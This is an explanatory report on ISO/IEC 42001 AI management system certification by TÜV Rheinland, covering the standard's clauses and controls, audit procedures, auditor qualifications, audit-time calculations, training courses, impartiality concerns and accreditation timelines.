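# TÜV Rheinland's audits and certification of AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001

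## The 2023 standard and what it shares with ISO/IEC 27001

ISO/IEC 42001 was the first international standard for AI management systems. An AI management system (AIMS) is the set of policies, roles, processes and records by which an organisation governs the AI it develops, provides or uses. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the standard on 18 December 2023 (iTeh Standards, *Information technology*, 2023). The standard is voluntary, and public or private organisations of any size can use it. An organisation can hire a certification body to audit it and, if it conforms, to issue a certificate.

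TÜV Rheinland, a testing, inspection and certification group based in Cologne, is one such certification body. It says its work goes back more than 150 years, and it reports revenue of €2.98 billion for 2025 and about 29,210 employees in June 2026. TÜV is short for the German for "technical inspection association", and other companies also use the letters. TÜV SÜD and TÜV NORD are separate firms that each sell their own certification against the same standard (TÜV SÜD, *ISO 42001*; TÜV NORD, *ISO 42001*), so "TÜV-certified" does not identify the auditor.

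### Certification and accreditation

ISO's *How to become a certification body* explains that ISO writes standards, while independent, mostly private certification bodies issue certificates in their own names and are responsible for them. A certificate that names an ISO standard therefore does not come from ISO, though people sometimes assume it does. ISO defines certification as an independent body's written assurance that a product, service or system meets specific requirements. In accreditation, an accreditation body formally recognises that the certification body itself works to international standards.

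A diagram by ISMS-AC (2026), the Japanese accreditation body for information-technology management systems, shows which standard applies at each level. The organisation has to meet ISO/IEC 42001. The certification body that audits it has to meet ISO/IEC 42006, a July 2025 standard written for this purpose, and the accreditation body has to meet ISO/IEC 17011. TÜV Rheinland's Japanese company has held ISMS-AC's accreditation since January 2026. TÜV Rheinland's *Building Trust in AI* (2026) calls this an accreditation "to ISO/IEC 42001", which is imprecise because the company is held to ISO/IEC 42006 and audits its clients against ISO/IEC 42001.

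A certification body may work without accreditation. ISO notes that an unaccredited body is not necessarily disreputable, but its clients lack independent confirmation that the auditor is competent.

### The management clauses

ISO sells the standard for 225 Swiss francs. The Bureau of Indian Standards' identical edition, *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), is free to read. The requirements themselves are in clauses 4 to 10.

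Clause 4, on context, requires the organisation to consider the intended purpose of its AI systems, determine its role in relation to them, and document the boundaries of the management system. ISMS-AC reduces the roles to three. An AI producer designs, develops, tests and deploys products or services that use AI; an AI provider supplies them; an AI customer uses them. An organisation can hold several roles at once. The standard also lists authorities, partners such as data suppliers, and "AI subjects", the people whose data a system processes or whom it otherwise affects. An organisation's role can determine which requirements and controls apply, and to what extent.

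Clause 5 requires top management to adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. Clause 6 covers planning, including risk, and clause 7 covers resources, staff competence, communication and document control. Clause 8 requires the organisation to carry out its plans. Under clause 9 it must measure the results, audit itself and report the findings to top management, and under clause 10 it must correct failures and remove their causes. The sequence follows the Plan-Do-Check-Act cycle common to management standards.

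Risk takes up the largest part of clause 6. The organisation first sets criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks. It then identifies risks that help or hinder its AI objectives, estimates their consequences for itself, individuals and societies, judges their likelihood where it can, and ranks them for treatment. Repeated assessments must give consistent and comparable results. Designated managers must approve the treatment plan and any remaining risk.

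Clause 6.1.4 separately requires the organisation to assess what a system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could do to individuals, groups and societies, in the technical and social setting where it runs. This impact assessment overlaps with the risk assessment, but it starts with the people affected. The risk assessment starts with the organisation's objectives, so it could miss a harm that threatens none of them. The organisation must document the results of the impact assessment and take them into account in the risk assessment, but it need not publish them.

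*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) describes the impact assessment as required only for systems with high potential impact. The clause contains no such limit, but the guidance leaves each organisation to define the circumstances that call for an assessment, so a company may well reserve the full assessment for its more consequential systems.

### The 38 controls of Annex A

The standard defines a control as any measure that maintains or changes a risk. Annex A lists 38 controls under nine headings: policies (3), internal organisation (2), resources (5), impact assessment (4), the AI system's life cycle (9), data (5), information for interested parties (4), use (3), and relations with suppliers and customers (3).

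Published counts differ because the annex has nine headings but ten objectives. Eight headings have one objective each. The life-cycle heading has two, one for the part on managing development responsibly and one for the part on the stages from specification to event logs. TÜV NORD, which counts nine "domains", and ISMS-AC, which counts ten control objectives, are both right. Dhiman's "nine control objectives" gives the number of headings as the number of objectives.

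An organisation works out which controls its risks call for, then compares them with the 38 in Annex A to make sure it has overlooked nothing necessary. It need not adopt all 38, and it may add controls of its own. It records the result in a "statement of applicability", which lists the necessary controls and gives a reason for each inclusion and exclusion. Annex B advises on how to implement each control, and organisations need not justify departures from that advice.

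### An example: screening job applicants

A hypothetical example shows how the requirements connect. A software company sells employers a chatbot that questions job applicants and ranks them for interview. It built the chatbot on a language model from an outside supplier.

The company first defines its roles and scope. It is a producer because it develops the chatbot, a provider because it sells it, and a customer of the firm that supplies the language model. The employers are its customers and the applicants are AI subjects. It then writes a scope such as "design, operation and support of the applicant-screening chatbot", which leaves out the AI tool in the accounts department.

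Top management adopts an AI policy, and the company names fair treatment of applicants as one of its objectives. Its risk criteria might rule out any error that systematically lowers one group's chances. The risk assessment then identifies several risks: the examples used to tune the chatbot came from past hires, most of them young; the supplier may update the language model and change the rankings overnight; and applicants may type hidden instructions to raise their own ranking. The company records the consequences, likelihood and level of each risk.

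For the impact assessment, Annex B suggests asking whether a system affects people's legal position or life opportunities, as job screening does. It also mentions the needs of elderly and disabled people and of workers, and lists access to employment as an effect on society. The assessment should also cover foreseeable misuse. For example, an employer could reject everyone below a cut-off without reading a single transcript. If the company had rated that risk as minor because it would not reduce sales, it would have reason to revise the rating after the impact assessment.

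Next come the controls. From Annex A the company might choose:

- requirements for data quality and a record of where the data came from
- tests before release, with written criteria
- monitoring and event logs while the chatbot runs
- a channel through which applicants can report unfair results
- a process for checking that the supplier's model fits the company's approach
- information for employers on the chatbot's limits, and on when a recruiter should overrule it

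If the company prepares no data itself, it might exclude the control on data preparation and state the reason in its statement of applicability.

Clause 9.2 requires the company to conduct internal audits at planned intervals and to select auditors who will be objective. They check whether the company's practice follows the standard and its own rules. If the supplier replaces its language model without repeating the risk assessment, which clause 8.2 requires after a significant change, the auditor records a nonconformity. The company then has to correct it, find the cause and look for similar gaps elsewhere. The certification body conducts a separate external audit in two stages.

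### No pass mark for the model

None of these steps sets how well the chatbot must perform. ISO's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023) describes the standard as a way of managing AI across an organisation "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications". Dhiman likewise says that the standard governs an organisation's processes, and that context, contract or law must define which risks are unacceptable.

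The guidance on monitoring in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition makes this concrete. It uses the F1 score, a common measure for systems that sort cases into classes. F1 combines precision P (here, the share of recommended applicants who really are suitable) with recall R (the share of suitable applicants whom the chatbot recommends):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

With a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.60, the chatbot has an F1 score of about 0.69. The guidance allows the organisation to choose F1 as its measure and set the value it expects the system to reach. The same chatbot would therefore pass at a company with a target of 0.65 and fail at one with a target of 0.75. The guidance recommends drawing on expert advice and on how well people do the job without AI, but it doesn't specify a value. A good overall score also wouldn't show that the chatbot is fair, since it could reach 0.69 across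 all applicants and do far worse for those over fifty. The company also decides whether to measure that gap and how large a gap to tolerate.

The standard sets no single error rate because the same text has to serve a hospital, a bank and a food producer, and no one rate would suit them all. An auditor can still object if the company has no criteria, never measures against them or ignores the results. If a system misses the company's criteria, the guidance tells the company to "reconsider or manage the deficiencies", but does not tell it to withdraw the system.

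### What a certified company can reuse

Most of the requirements in clauses 4 to 10 are older than ISO/IEC 42001. ISO gives its management system standards a common structure, with identical clause numbers, titles and core wording. ISO/IEC 27001, which covers information security, and ISO 9001, which covers quality management, both use this structure. A company with a working ISO/IEC 27001 system therefore already has a good deal of what ISO/IEC 42001 requires.

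| Clause of ISO/IEC 42001 | What the company can carry over from ISO/IEC 27001 | What it has to add |
|---|---|---|
| 4 Context | Method for setting scope and listing interested parties | Its role towards its AI systems and their intended purpose |
| 5 Leadership | Reporting lines, approval of policies | An AI policy |
| 6 Planning | Risk method, format of the statement of applicability | AI risk criteria, impact assessment, comparison with the 38 controls |
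| 7 Support | Document control, training records | Evidence of competence in AI |
| 8 Operation | Change control, supervision of suppliers | Repeated impact assessments, controls over the AI life cycle |
| 9 Evaluation | Internal audit programme, management review | Measures of AI performance, auditors who understand them |
| 10 Improvement | Corrective-action procedure | Little |

TÜV NORD, a certification body, says the AI standard overlaps with ISO/IEC 27001 in risk management, supplier management and audits, and names training data and the model life cycle as new. DQS, another certification body, considers the approach to corrective action identical across the standards, though its table lists this under clause 10.1 instead of 10.2, where it appears in the published AI standard. Both firms benefit if clients think a further certificate is easy to get, but the text of the standard supports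 their claims on these clauses.

The larger difference is in what each system protects. An ISO/IEC 27001 system protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. If the screening company encrypted every transcript, restricted access and kept flawless backups, but its chatbot ranked older applicants unfairly, the unfair ranking would not count as a failure under its ISO/IEC 27001 system.

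Even within security, the two systems overlap only partly. *Interplay of ISMS and AIMS in context of the EU AI Act* (Pötsch, 2024) compares the German government's catalogue of security measures, which is compatible with ISO/IEC 27001, with a European framework for AI security. Existing modules on cloud services, outsourcing, backups and data protection could also be used for AI, but four new ones were needed, on governance, data, models and platforms. According to Pötsch, the ISO standards do not clearly define where the security system ends and the AI system begins, so each company has to decide for itself. He thinks an AIMS then takes "minimal effort", but he based this on a comparison of documents and did not measure the work in any company.

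ISO/IEC 27701 covers the management of personal data. It began as an extension of ISO/IEC 27001, and ISMS-AC opened a separate accreditation scheme for it in 2026. A company that holds this certificate already knows which personal data it processes and in what capacity, and it can reuse its procedures for data breaches. Its privacy assessments also help, but under the AI standard's guidance the company should check whether they cover AI adequately. For the chatbot, a privacy assessment would cover the storage of applicants' answers but might omit the ranking.

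Annex D of ISO/IEC 42001 lists risk management, software development and the supply chain as areas where it and ISO 9001 complement each other. A quality system also obliges a company to find out what its customers need, which is similar to the control on customer expectations in Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001. Here the customers are the employers, while the impact assessment covers the applicants, who bear the consequences of a bad ranking.

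TÜV Rheinland uses this overlap in its marketing. *Why ISO/IEC 42001 matters for your organization* offers a "fast-track" checklist to companies that hold both ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 27701 certificates, and tells them that they have "the practical prerequisites" for integrating the two into an AIMS. The offer doesn't list the clauses that such companies may treat as done or estimate the time saved. The claim is fair as a description of the shared clauses, but the screening company would still have to write its AI policy, assess what the chatbot does to applicants and decide how good its rankings must be.

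## How TÜV Rheinland trains, prepares and audits companies

TÜV Rheinland advertises five steps to certification: a pre-audit, an implementation plan, controls and processes, internal audits, and the certification itself. The client does most of this work, including finding the staff and money, putting the controls in place and auditing itself. TÜV Rheinland's auditors are involved in the fifth step, which its web page covers in a single sentence. TÜV Rheinland describes the pre-audit as an evaluation of the management system's current state, but doesn't say whether the client or its own auditors carry it out.

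Two standards govern the fifth step. ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to the certification of any management system, and ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements for AI. Most of their text is free to read in NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*, a checklist that India's accreditation board for certification bodies issued in April 2026. The checklist lacks the annexes on audit time, but JSA's *JIS Q 42006*, the Japanese Standards Association's draft translation of ISO/IEC 42006, includes them.

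Accreditation makes these rules binding. ISMS-AC's *ＡＩＭＳ認証機関認定基準及び指針* (2025), the criteria for certification bodies in Japan, adopts ISO/IEC 42006 unchanged, including its annexes. The US accreditation body ANAB also lists the standard among its requirements.

### Application and stage 1

In its application, the company states the scope it wants, its sites, any outsourced processes that affect conformity, and any consultant who helped it build the system. The certification body checks that it is itself competent to do the work, then accepts the application or declines it and gives reasons.

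The company proposes the scope, but the certification body must ensure that it includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. For example, the company that sells the applicant-screening chatbot could hardly certify the support desk and leave out how it tunes the chatbot.

Before the audit, the certification body also asks what the company won't let the auditors see. ISO/IEC 42006 gives source code and raw data as examples. If the auditors can't do their work properly without the material, the audit can't take place until the company arranges access. The company learns the auditors' names in advance and may object to any of them.

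Stage 1 is mainly a document review. The auditors study the design of the AIMS, including the AI policy and the risk assessment, and judge whether the company is ready for stage 2. They also review how the system handles the regulations of the regions it covers, which helps them choose what evidence to ask for later. Their written report names any weaknesses that could count as nonconformities at stage 2. The company then gets time to address them, and the certification body can postpone or cancel stage 2 if the problems are serious.

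### Stage 2 and the evidence

At stage 2, the auditors check whether the company does what it promises in its documents. After an opening meeting with management, they interview staff, watch people work and read records. At the screening company, an auditor might pick a few updates to the language model from the change log and ask for the risk assessment that followed each one. She might then ask the engineer who released an update why the test results were good enough, or trace an applicant's complaint from receipt to correction.

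The auditors check only samples. At the closing meeting, they must tell the client that they sampled and that this makes their conclusions somewhat uncertain. A clean audit therefore means they found no nonconformity in the records they examined.

Neither standard requires auditors to test the model. According to NABCB, every audit must include interviews, observation and a review of records. The list is open, so an auditor may also ask for a demonstration or look at code, but the audit is still of the management system.

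Under ISO/IEC 42006, the audit must determine whether the management system is effective, whether the company has identified the controls it needs to address its risks, and whether it has achieved its own AI objectives. Auditors come closest to examining the model itself when they assess the third point. If the screening company has set a minimum F1 score of 0.65, they should ask whether the chatbot reached it, and they would normally rely on the company's own measurements. An auditor who knows the subject may notice that the test data contained hardly any applicants over fifty, but someone would have to test the chatbot on such applicants to find out how it ranks them.

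Product certification is separate from AIMS certification. ISO (2025) allows a product certification scheme under ISO/IEC 17065 to use an AIMS certificate, but the certificate must state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services.

### Nonconformities and the decision

An auditor who finds a nonconformity records the requirement the company failed to meet and the evidence for it. The auditor may not suggest the cause or the remedy, because that would be consultancy. The company has to analyse the cause itself and present a correction within an agreed time.

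A major nonconformity is one that casts doubt on whether the management system can achieve its intended results. The company must correct it, and the certification body must verify the correction before issuing a certificate. If the certification body can't do so within six months of the last day of stage 2, it must repeat stage 2. For a minor nonconformity, the company only needs an acceptable plan to correct it, so a newly certified company may still have open findings.

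The auditors make a recommendation, but ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires that someone who took no part in the audit make the decision. ISO/IEC 42006 requires whoever reviews the audit report to know AI about as well as the auditors do. The person who signs the decision can have more general knowledge, provided a different employee reviewed the report. This separation protects against an auditor who has become too friendly with a client, though the reviewer still depends largely on what the auditor chose to write down.

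### Surveillance and renewal

A certificate is valid for at most three years. The certification body must carry out a surveillance audit at least once each calendar year, the first within twelve months of the certification decision. These audits need not cover the whole management system, but they always cover internal audits, management review, complaints, changes, earlier nonconformities and how the company advertises its certificate. If an audit finds no serious problems, the certification body can keep the certificate in force based on the lead auditor's positive conclusion, without a separate decision.

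A yearly visit is infrequent for a product whose supplier may replace the underlying model every few months. An annex to ISO/IEC 42006 partly addresses this by requiring the certification body to agree extra surveillance with the client when the AIMS covers high-risk or sensitive systems. The two parties can choose their own indicators of relevant changes in the AI system. If an indicator changes, the certification body must consider whether to act before the next regular audit.

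In the third year, a renewal audit covers all the requirements again, with a new stage 1 if the company or the law has changed a lot. Between scheduled audits, the certification body can audit at short notice, for instance after a complaint. It must suspend a certificate if the system fails seriously or persistently, or if the company refuses the required audits. A suspension usually lasts no more than six months. If the company hasn't solved the problem by the deadline, the certification body withdraws the certificate or removes the failing part from its scope.

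### Who may audit an AI management system

ISO/IEC 42006 requires each auditor to have education equivalent to university level, four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year of work related to AI systems. Auditors also need at least 24 hours of training that covers audits of AI management systems. They must have spent ten days auditing management systems in the past five years, or have taken part in three such audits.

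One year of experience with AI is not much, so the standard requires the audit team as a whole to know machine learning, data quality, bias, impact assessment and all the controls in Annex A. The team must also be able to trace signs of an incident that seriously harmed people back to the part of the management system that failed. A technical expert can advise the team but may not act as an auditor. The certification body can hire individual auditors but may not outsource the audit to another organisation.

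Lead auditors normally need experience from three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. During a transition period, which by JSA's reading covers the two years after 2025, three ISO/IEC 27001 audits are enough. In late 2026, a company's lead auditor may therefore have audit experience only in information security. There was probably no other way to find enough lead auditors for such a new standard, but companies have reason to ask about the audit team's background, which the certification body must provide on request.

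### How long an audit takes

The calculation of audit time starts from the number of people who work on the AI life cycle, which can be far smaller than the total workforce. A table converts this number into eight-hour auditor days. An AI producer with up to ten such people needs 5 days, and one with 86 to 125 needs 12. Organisations that only provide or only use AI need about two-thirds of a producer's time, and those with several roles need about a third more than a producer.

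Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*, a guide from a US accounting firm, gives the same figures for up to 175 people. But it advises companies to count third-party vendors, whereas the annex counts contract staff but not external service providers. This difference could change the length of the audit for a company near the edge of a headcount band.

The certification body then adjusts the figure for five things: the number of regulatory frameworks, AI systems, high-risk or sensitive systems, contracts with third parties, and controls beyond those in Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001. Suppose that 40 people at the screening company work on the chatbot, that it sells in two jurisdictions, and that it has seven relevant supplier contracts and three controls of its own. With the annex's suggested additions, the first audit comes to:

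| Item | Auditor days |
|---|---|
| 40 people, several AI roles | 11.5 |
| Second regulatory framework | 1.0 |
| One high-risk AI system | 0.5 to 2.0 |
| Two contracts beyond the first five | 0.2 |
| Three controls beyond Annex A | 0.3 |
| Total | 13.5 to 15.0 |

Normally at least 70% of this time, here about 9.5 to 10.5 days, should go into the audit itself, on the premises or by video, and the rest into planning and reporting. Each year of surveillance takes about a third of the initial time, or 4.5 to 5 days, and renewal takes at least two-thirds, or 9 to 10 days. From the first audit through the first renewal, the company would pay for roughly 31.5 to 35 auditor days. TÜV Rheinland prices its audits by individual offer, so the total cost can't be calculated from public prices.

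The additions in the table are guidance, and the same annex offers a second method. It scores the business and its AI systems, then raises or lowers the initial figure by a percentage. If the screening company counts as a regulated business that depends heavily on its supplier, the second method adds between 10% and 50%, for a total of about 12.7 to 17.3 days. Two certification bodies could therefore follow the rules and still reach totals more than four days apart for the same client.

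One of the annex's examples is a company with 10,500 employees that uses an AI system to track everyone's working hours and efficiency. Only 427 of them count as involved in the AI life cycle. Because the company only uses the system, its audit starts at 11 days, and a second regulatory framework brings the total to 12. In the example, the effect on employees' rights counts as a sensitive purpose but adds no time, because the initial figure already allows for one such purpose. The annex permits extra time for systems with large effects on people, but in this example the thousands of employees monitored make no difference to the length of the audit.

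### Combined audits

A company that already holds an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate will often want one audit for both that standard and ISO/IEC 42001, since the two have much in common. ISO/IEC 42006 allows this if the audit still meets every requirement for the AIMS and its quality doesn't suffer. The company may also keep a single set of documents, as long as the AIMS and its links to the other systems are easy to identify. The audit report has to show the AI elements clearly.

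The security and AI halves use different headcounts. For security, European Accreditation's *Question 48.5 Audit time determination* quotes a rule that counts everyone who works under the organisation's control. If the screening company has 200 employees, the security half starts from 200 and the AI half from 40.

ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires certification bodies to consider whether an audit is combined when they set the audit time, but the five AI factors include no reduction for this, and the calculated time is a minimum under the annex. The client probably saves more on its own preparation than on auditor days for the AIMS. Security could also dominate the combined audit, because ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires its leader to have deep knowledge of only one of the standards. ISO/IEC 42006's requirements for the whole team are therefore most important in combined audits.

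### The courses

TÜV Rheinland's training arm, the TÜV Rheinland Academy, and its national companies sell courses to people who build AI management systems and to people who audit them. A personal certificate from such a course doesn't certify the holder's employer.

The simplest course is *製造業界向けISO/IEC 42001:2023規格解釈講座*, a one-day introduction for manufacturers in Japan. It explains the standard's requirements through AI uses such as quality control, predictive maintenance and detecting defective goods. The course costs 55,000 yen including tax and runs on Zoom from 9:30 to 17:00 on 19 March, 25 June, 8 September and 17 December 2026. A lead auditor from TÜV Rheinland Japan or a contract instructor teaches it. Participants receive a certificate of attendance, and the programme lists no examination. Companies can also book the course in-house, with versions for internal audits and for supplier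 audits.

TÜV Rheinland's Indian academy offers an *ISO 42001 Lead Auditor Training & Certification course on AI Management Systems*, which has 40 lessons and starts at 40,000 rupees, or 47,200 with tax. It is meant for internal auditors, among others. Participants take an online assessment beforehand, practise planning, interviewing and reporting, and receive a certificate of completion.

People who take an e-learning version, TÜV Rheinland's *ISO/IEC 42001 AI Management Systems Lead Auditor*, and pass an examination receive a personal certification at one of three grades. The lowest, "provisional auditor", requires no experience, so an employer can infer little more from it than that the holder passed the lead auditor examination. An "auditor" needs two years of professional experience, including one in AI, and 200 hours of auditing. A "lead auditor" needs five years, including two in AI,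 and 300 hours of auditing.

PECB, a Canadian company that certifies professionals, issues the personal certificates for some of TÜV Rheinland's courses, including the *ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Auditor Certification* in the Philippines. The *ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Implementer eLearning* is for people who set up the management system inside a company, and they can also apply for a PECB certificate after the examination. Beginners can take a self-study foundation course.

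### Selling help to future clients

TÜV Rheinland can thus earn money from a company before auditing it. An auditor has a reason to find that the work went well if colleagues trained the client's staff, or if the auditor told the client a year earlier where its gaps were. ISO/IEC 17021-1 lists training and marketing among the possible threats to impartiality.

The standards allow a certification body to teach a course that is open to the public if it provides only generic and publicly available information. The body may not give a client company-specific advice, recommend particular solutions or carry out the client's internal audits. ISO adds that it may not get round the ban on internal audits by "renaming the activity as inspection, assessment or similar". The ban on consultancy also covers companies under the certification body's control. If a related company has advised the client, the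 recognised remedy is to wait two years before certifying the client.

The public course in Japan is permitted as long as the teacher keeps to general material. The in-house version is less clear-cut, because ISO/IEC 42006 expressly excludes in-house and client-specific training from the exemption. This doesn't ban every in-house course, but TÜV Rheinland Japan couldn't rely on the exemption if it taught a company's staff and then certified the company. It would have to show that the instructor gave no advice on that company's system, which is difficult if the staff ask about their own work, as they presumably will. The Indian academy advertises in-house training "designed around your operations", which sounds even closer to advice.

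The pre-audit has a similar problem. ISO/IEC 42006 permits a check before the audit only if its sole purpose is to determine the scope and the client's readiness. The check must not lead to advice or justify a shorter certification audit. TÜV Rheinland places the pre-audit before the implementation plan, when a company mostly wants to know what to fix. If TÜV Rheinland's own auditors do it, they may report, for example, that the impact assessment is missing, but they may not explain how the company should write one. There is no conflict if the company or an independent consultant does the pre-audit. The advertisement alone doesn't prove a breach, because it doesn't specify who does the work or what the client receives.

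Outsiders can check some of this because a certification body has to publish its audit process, impartiality policy and complaints procedure. If asked, it also has to confirm whether a certificate is valid and state its scope, except in special cases such as security. The certificate names the version of the statement of applicability it is based on, so a customer can ask the company for that document.

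The audit report, the nonconformities and the calculation of audit time normally stay confidential, but the accreditation body can examine them, and its assessors can observe an audit. The rules don't require anyone to publish which certified companies also bought training or a pre-audit, so a customer who wants to know has to ask the company.

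## Accreditation in 2025 and 2026, and the certificate's standing in EU law

Two TÜV Rheinland companies are accredited to certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001. ANAB accredited TÜV Rheinland of North America on 4 September 2025, and ISMS-AC accredited TÜV Rheinland Japan on 14 January 2026. TÜV Rheinland Cert GmbH, the group's German certification company, has no known accreditation for this standard from Germany's DAkkS or any other national accreditation body.

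### Why certificates can come before accreditation

Accreditation is voluntary, and a certification body obtains it for one standard at a time. TÜV Rheinland of North America has held ANAB accreditation for quality management since 1995 but had to apply separately for AI management. In September 2026 it applied for accreditation for ISO 22301, the business continuity standard, according to ANAB's list of applicants.

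ANAB's *Management Systems Accreditation Manual* (2021) also requires an applicant to have at least one complete client file, from the application to the certification decision and a draft certificate, before ANAB assesses its office. ANAB's assessors then watch the applicant's auditors conduct a stage 1 and a stage 2 audit at a real company, with one assessor for each auditor. An applicant therefore needs a client before it can be accredited. DQS, for example, was promoting ISO/IEC 42001 certification in April 2025, ten months before it announced its ANAB accreditation.

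Accreditation adds a check on the auditor. The certification body applying for it must resolve every nonconformity that ANAB finds, and a committee then decides whether to grant accreditation. Accreditation lasts up to five years, and each year ANAB normally assesses the body's office and watches one audit for each standard. If a client refuses to let ANAB watch, the certification body must remove ANAB's symbol from the client's certificate or withdraw the certificate. One observed audit a year is a small sample for a body with many clients, but an unaccredited body doesn't have to let any accreditation assessor watch its audits.

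Accreditation doesn't cover certificates issued before it. A client certified earlier normally has to pass a surveillance or renewal audit after the accreditation date to receive a certificate with ANAB's symbol. Clients whose audits ANAB observed can receive one immediately, and a certification body with an earlier accreditation from a recognised accreditation body can ask for an exception. No certificate with the symbol may be dated before the accreditation, so an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from TÜV Rheinland of North America dated August 2025 should not have it. If a certificate covers several standards, it must show which of them the accreditation includes.

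### ISO/IEC 42006 and the ANAB accreditation

Some accreditation bodies started before ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for AI auditors, was final. ANAB opened its programme in January 2024, a month after ISO/IEC 42001 came out (ANSI's *ISO/IEC 42001 AI Management Systems*). The Dutch accreditation body ran a pilot with three certification bodies, which shared the development costs equally (RvA's *Pilot for accreditation of certification of AI management systems under ISO 42001*). The Standards Council of Canada accredited its first certification body against a draft of ISO/IEC 42006, then began moving that body to the final text (IAF, 2025).

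ISO/IEC 42006 appeared on 7 July 2025, and ISMS-AC opened its accreditation scheme the next day. The standard gives accreditation bodies the same published criteria, which makes it easier for them to trust one another's decisions. According to ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001*, applicants to ANAB must also meet its Accreditation Rule 59.

ANAB accredited TÜV Rheinland of North America 59 days after the final text of ISO/IEC 42006 appeared. Under its manual, ANAB schedules assessments about 120 days ahead and can carry them out up to twelve months before the decision, so it probably arranged at least some of this assessment while the standard was still a draft. The accreditation document doesn't specify which text the assessors used. A company certified in autumn 2025 could reasonably ask, though the answer matters less with each yearly assessment.

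ANAB's *Scope of Accreditation* (2026) also lists industries for some standards, including information technology, education and health for quality management. It lists none for AI management. TÜV Rheinland of North America can therefore audit the AI management system of a hospital or a bank under the same accreditation, but the document does not indicate that ANAB separately examined the company's knowledge of either industry. The Canadian accreditation body concluded from its own work that ISO/IEC 42001 is deliberately general. For higher-risk uses, it recommends adding an industry scheme with testable criteria and sampling rules, as forestry and food safety already have.

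### What the list of offices permits

The same document lists 33 offices in 30 countries and territories outside the United States, including those in Cologne, Yokohama, São Paulo and Mexico City. A reader could easily take this for a list of offices that are each allowed to issue accredited AI certificates.

ANAB compiled the list under its Accreditation Rule 6, which implements a document by the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), the world association of accreditation bodies until 2026. IAF's *Accreditation Assessment of Conformity Assessment Bodies with Activities in Multiple Countries* (2023) requires certification bodies to report where they have offices and staff, and how many certificates they issue in each country. This information helps the accreditation body plan its assessments and, according to a note in the document, is not for "granting prior permission" to certify in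 a country.

The accredited company is TÜV Rheinland of North America, Inc., in Boxborough, Massachusetts. The listing therefore gives the Cologne office no accreditation of its own. Other offices can work on the American company's behalf, for example by supplying auditors, but its accreditation wouldn't cover an AI certificate that TÜV Rheinland Cert GmbH issued in its own name. A company can become a client even if its country, say Norway, has no office.

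Only Buenos Aires is marked as a "critical" location. The IAF document requires accreditation bodies to visit each office that performs or manages key activities for an assessment at least once per accreditation period, and to sample the others. IAS's *Accreditation Assessment of Conformity Assessment Bodies with Activities in Multiple Countries* (2021), a presentation by a US accreditation body, lists examples of key activities, including developing procedures and approving, monitoring and assigning auditors. Buenos Aires presumably does some of this work, but not necessarily for AI, since the list of locations covers all of the company's accredited standards together. Because Cologne is not marked as critical, ANAB could go a whole accreditation period without assessing that office.

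### The claim to be first in Japan

TÜV Rheinland (2026) said on 20 January that its Japanese company was the first certification body in Japan to be accredited for ISO/IEC 42001. It repeated the claim on 4 February, when it held a press conference and a certificate ceremony in Tokyo.

JIPDEC's *ISMS-ACが国内の認証機関に対して初のAIMS認定* (2026) announces ISMS-AC's first accreditations for AI management systems and lists SGS Japan and TÜV Rheinland Japan. JIPDEC, the foundation from which ISMS-AC separated in 2018, published this official notice on 14 January. ISMS-AC gives the same account in a June 2026 presentation, with one date for both accreditations, so TÜV Rheinland Japan was one of the first two companies that ISMS-AC accredited for AI management systems. The notice lists SGS first but doesn't indicate that either company was accredited earlier that day.

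"First in Japan" also means first under the Japanese accreditation body. ANAB, the American accreditation body, lists a Yokohama office at the same address as TÜV Rheinland Japan's headquarters. From September 2025, a Japanese company could in principle obtain a certificate under the American accreditation. NTT DATA, a Japanese IT services company, had its TÜV Rheinland certificate before the Japanese accreditation existed.

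### TÜV Rheinland among its rivals

TÜV Rheinland gained accreditation after some competitors and before others. The British firm BSI and the Norwegian firm DNV obtained Dutch accreditation about nine months before ANAB accredited TÜV Rheinland of North America (BSI (2024); DNV). ANAB had already accredited SGS, a Swiss group, by then (SGS, *New ANSI ANAB Accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001* (2025)). Three German competitors followed, first DEKRA (*International AI Management System (AIMS) ISO/IEC 42001* (2025)), then TÜV NORD and DQS (2026).

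BSI has since received more accreditations than TÜV Rheinland. It announced one from UKAS, the British accreditation body, in November 2025 (BSI (2025)) and one from ANAB in March 2026 (BSI (2026)).

| Date | Certification body | Accreditation body |
|---|---|---|
| 9 December 2024 | BSI | RvA, Netherlands |
| 16 December 2024 | DNV | RvA, Netherlands |
| 29 April 2025 | SGS | ANAB, United States |
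| **4 September 2025** | **TÜV Rheinland of North America** | **ANAB, United States** |
| 4 November 2025 | DEKRA | ANAB, United States |
| 17 November 2025 | BSI | UKAS, United Kingdom |
| **14 January 2026** | **TÜV Rheinland Japan**, SGS Japan | **ISMS-AC, Japan** |
| 30 January 2026 | TÜV NORD | UKAS and RvA |
| 26 February 2026 | DQS | ANAB, United States |
| 10 March 2026 | BSI | ANAB, United States |

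The dates for TÜV Rheinland and SGS Japan are accreditation dates. The others are the dates of announcements or, for TÜV NORD, of a handover ceremony, so those accreditations may be somewhat older, and gaps of a few weeks between the dates mean little.

TÜV SÜD's American company applied to ANAB on 30 March 2026 and was still on the list of applicants in November. TUV USA, which belongs to the TÜV NORD group, joined the list on 9 November. Other companies in either group may be accredited.

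Early accreditation does not prove that a certification body's audits are better. BSI, DNV and SGS all announced their first accreditations before the final ISO/IEC 42006 was published. UKAS describes BSI's British accreditation as the result of a pilot and a detailed assessment of its technical capability, but certification bodies do not publish the results of such assessments in a form that clients can compare. Clients will find it more useful to know which company will issue the certificate, which accreditation body's symbol will be on it and whether their own customers accept that accreditation.

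### Recognition in other countries

Accreditation bodies sign mutual recognition arrangements so that a certificate issued in one country can be accepted in another. Peers from other accreditation bodies regularly evaluate each signatory. According to IAF, the arrangements aim to assure users that certification bodies in other economies work to the same standards as those in their own.

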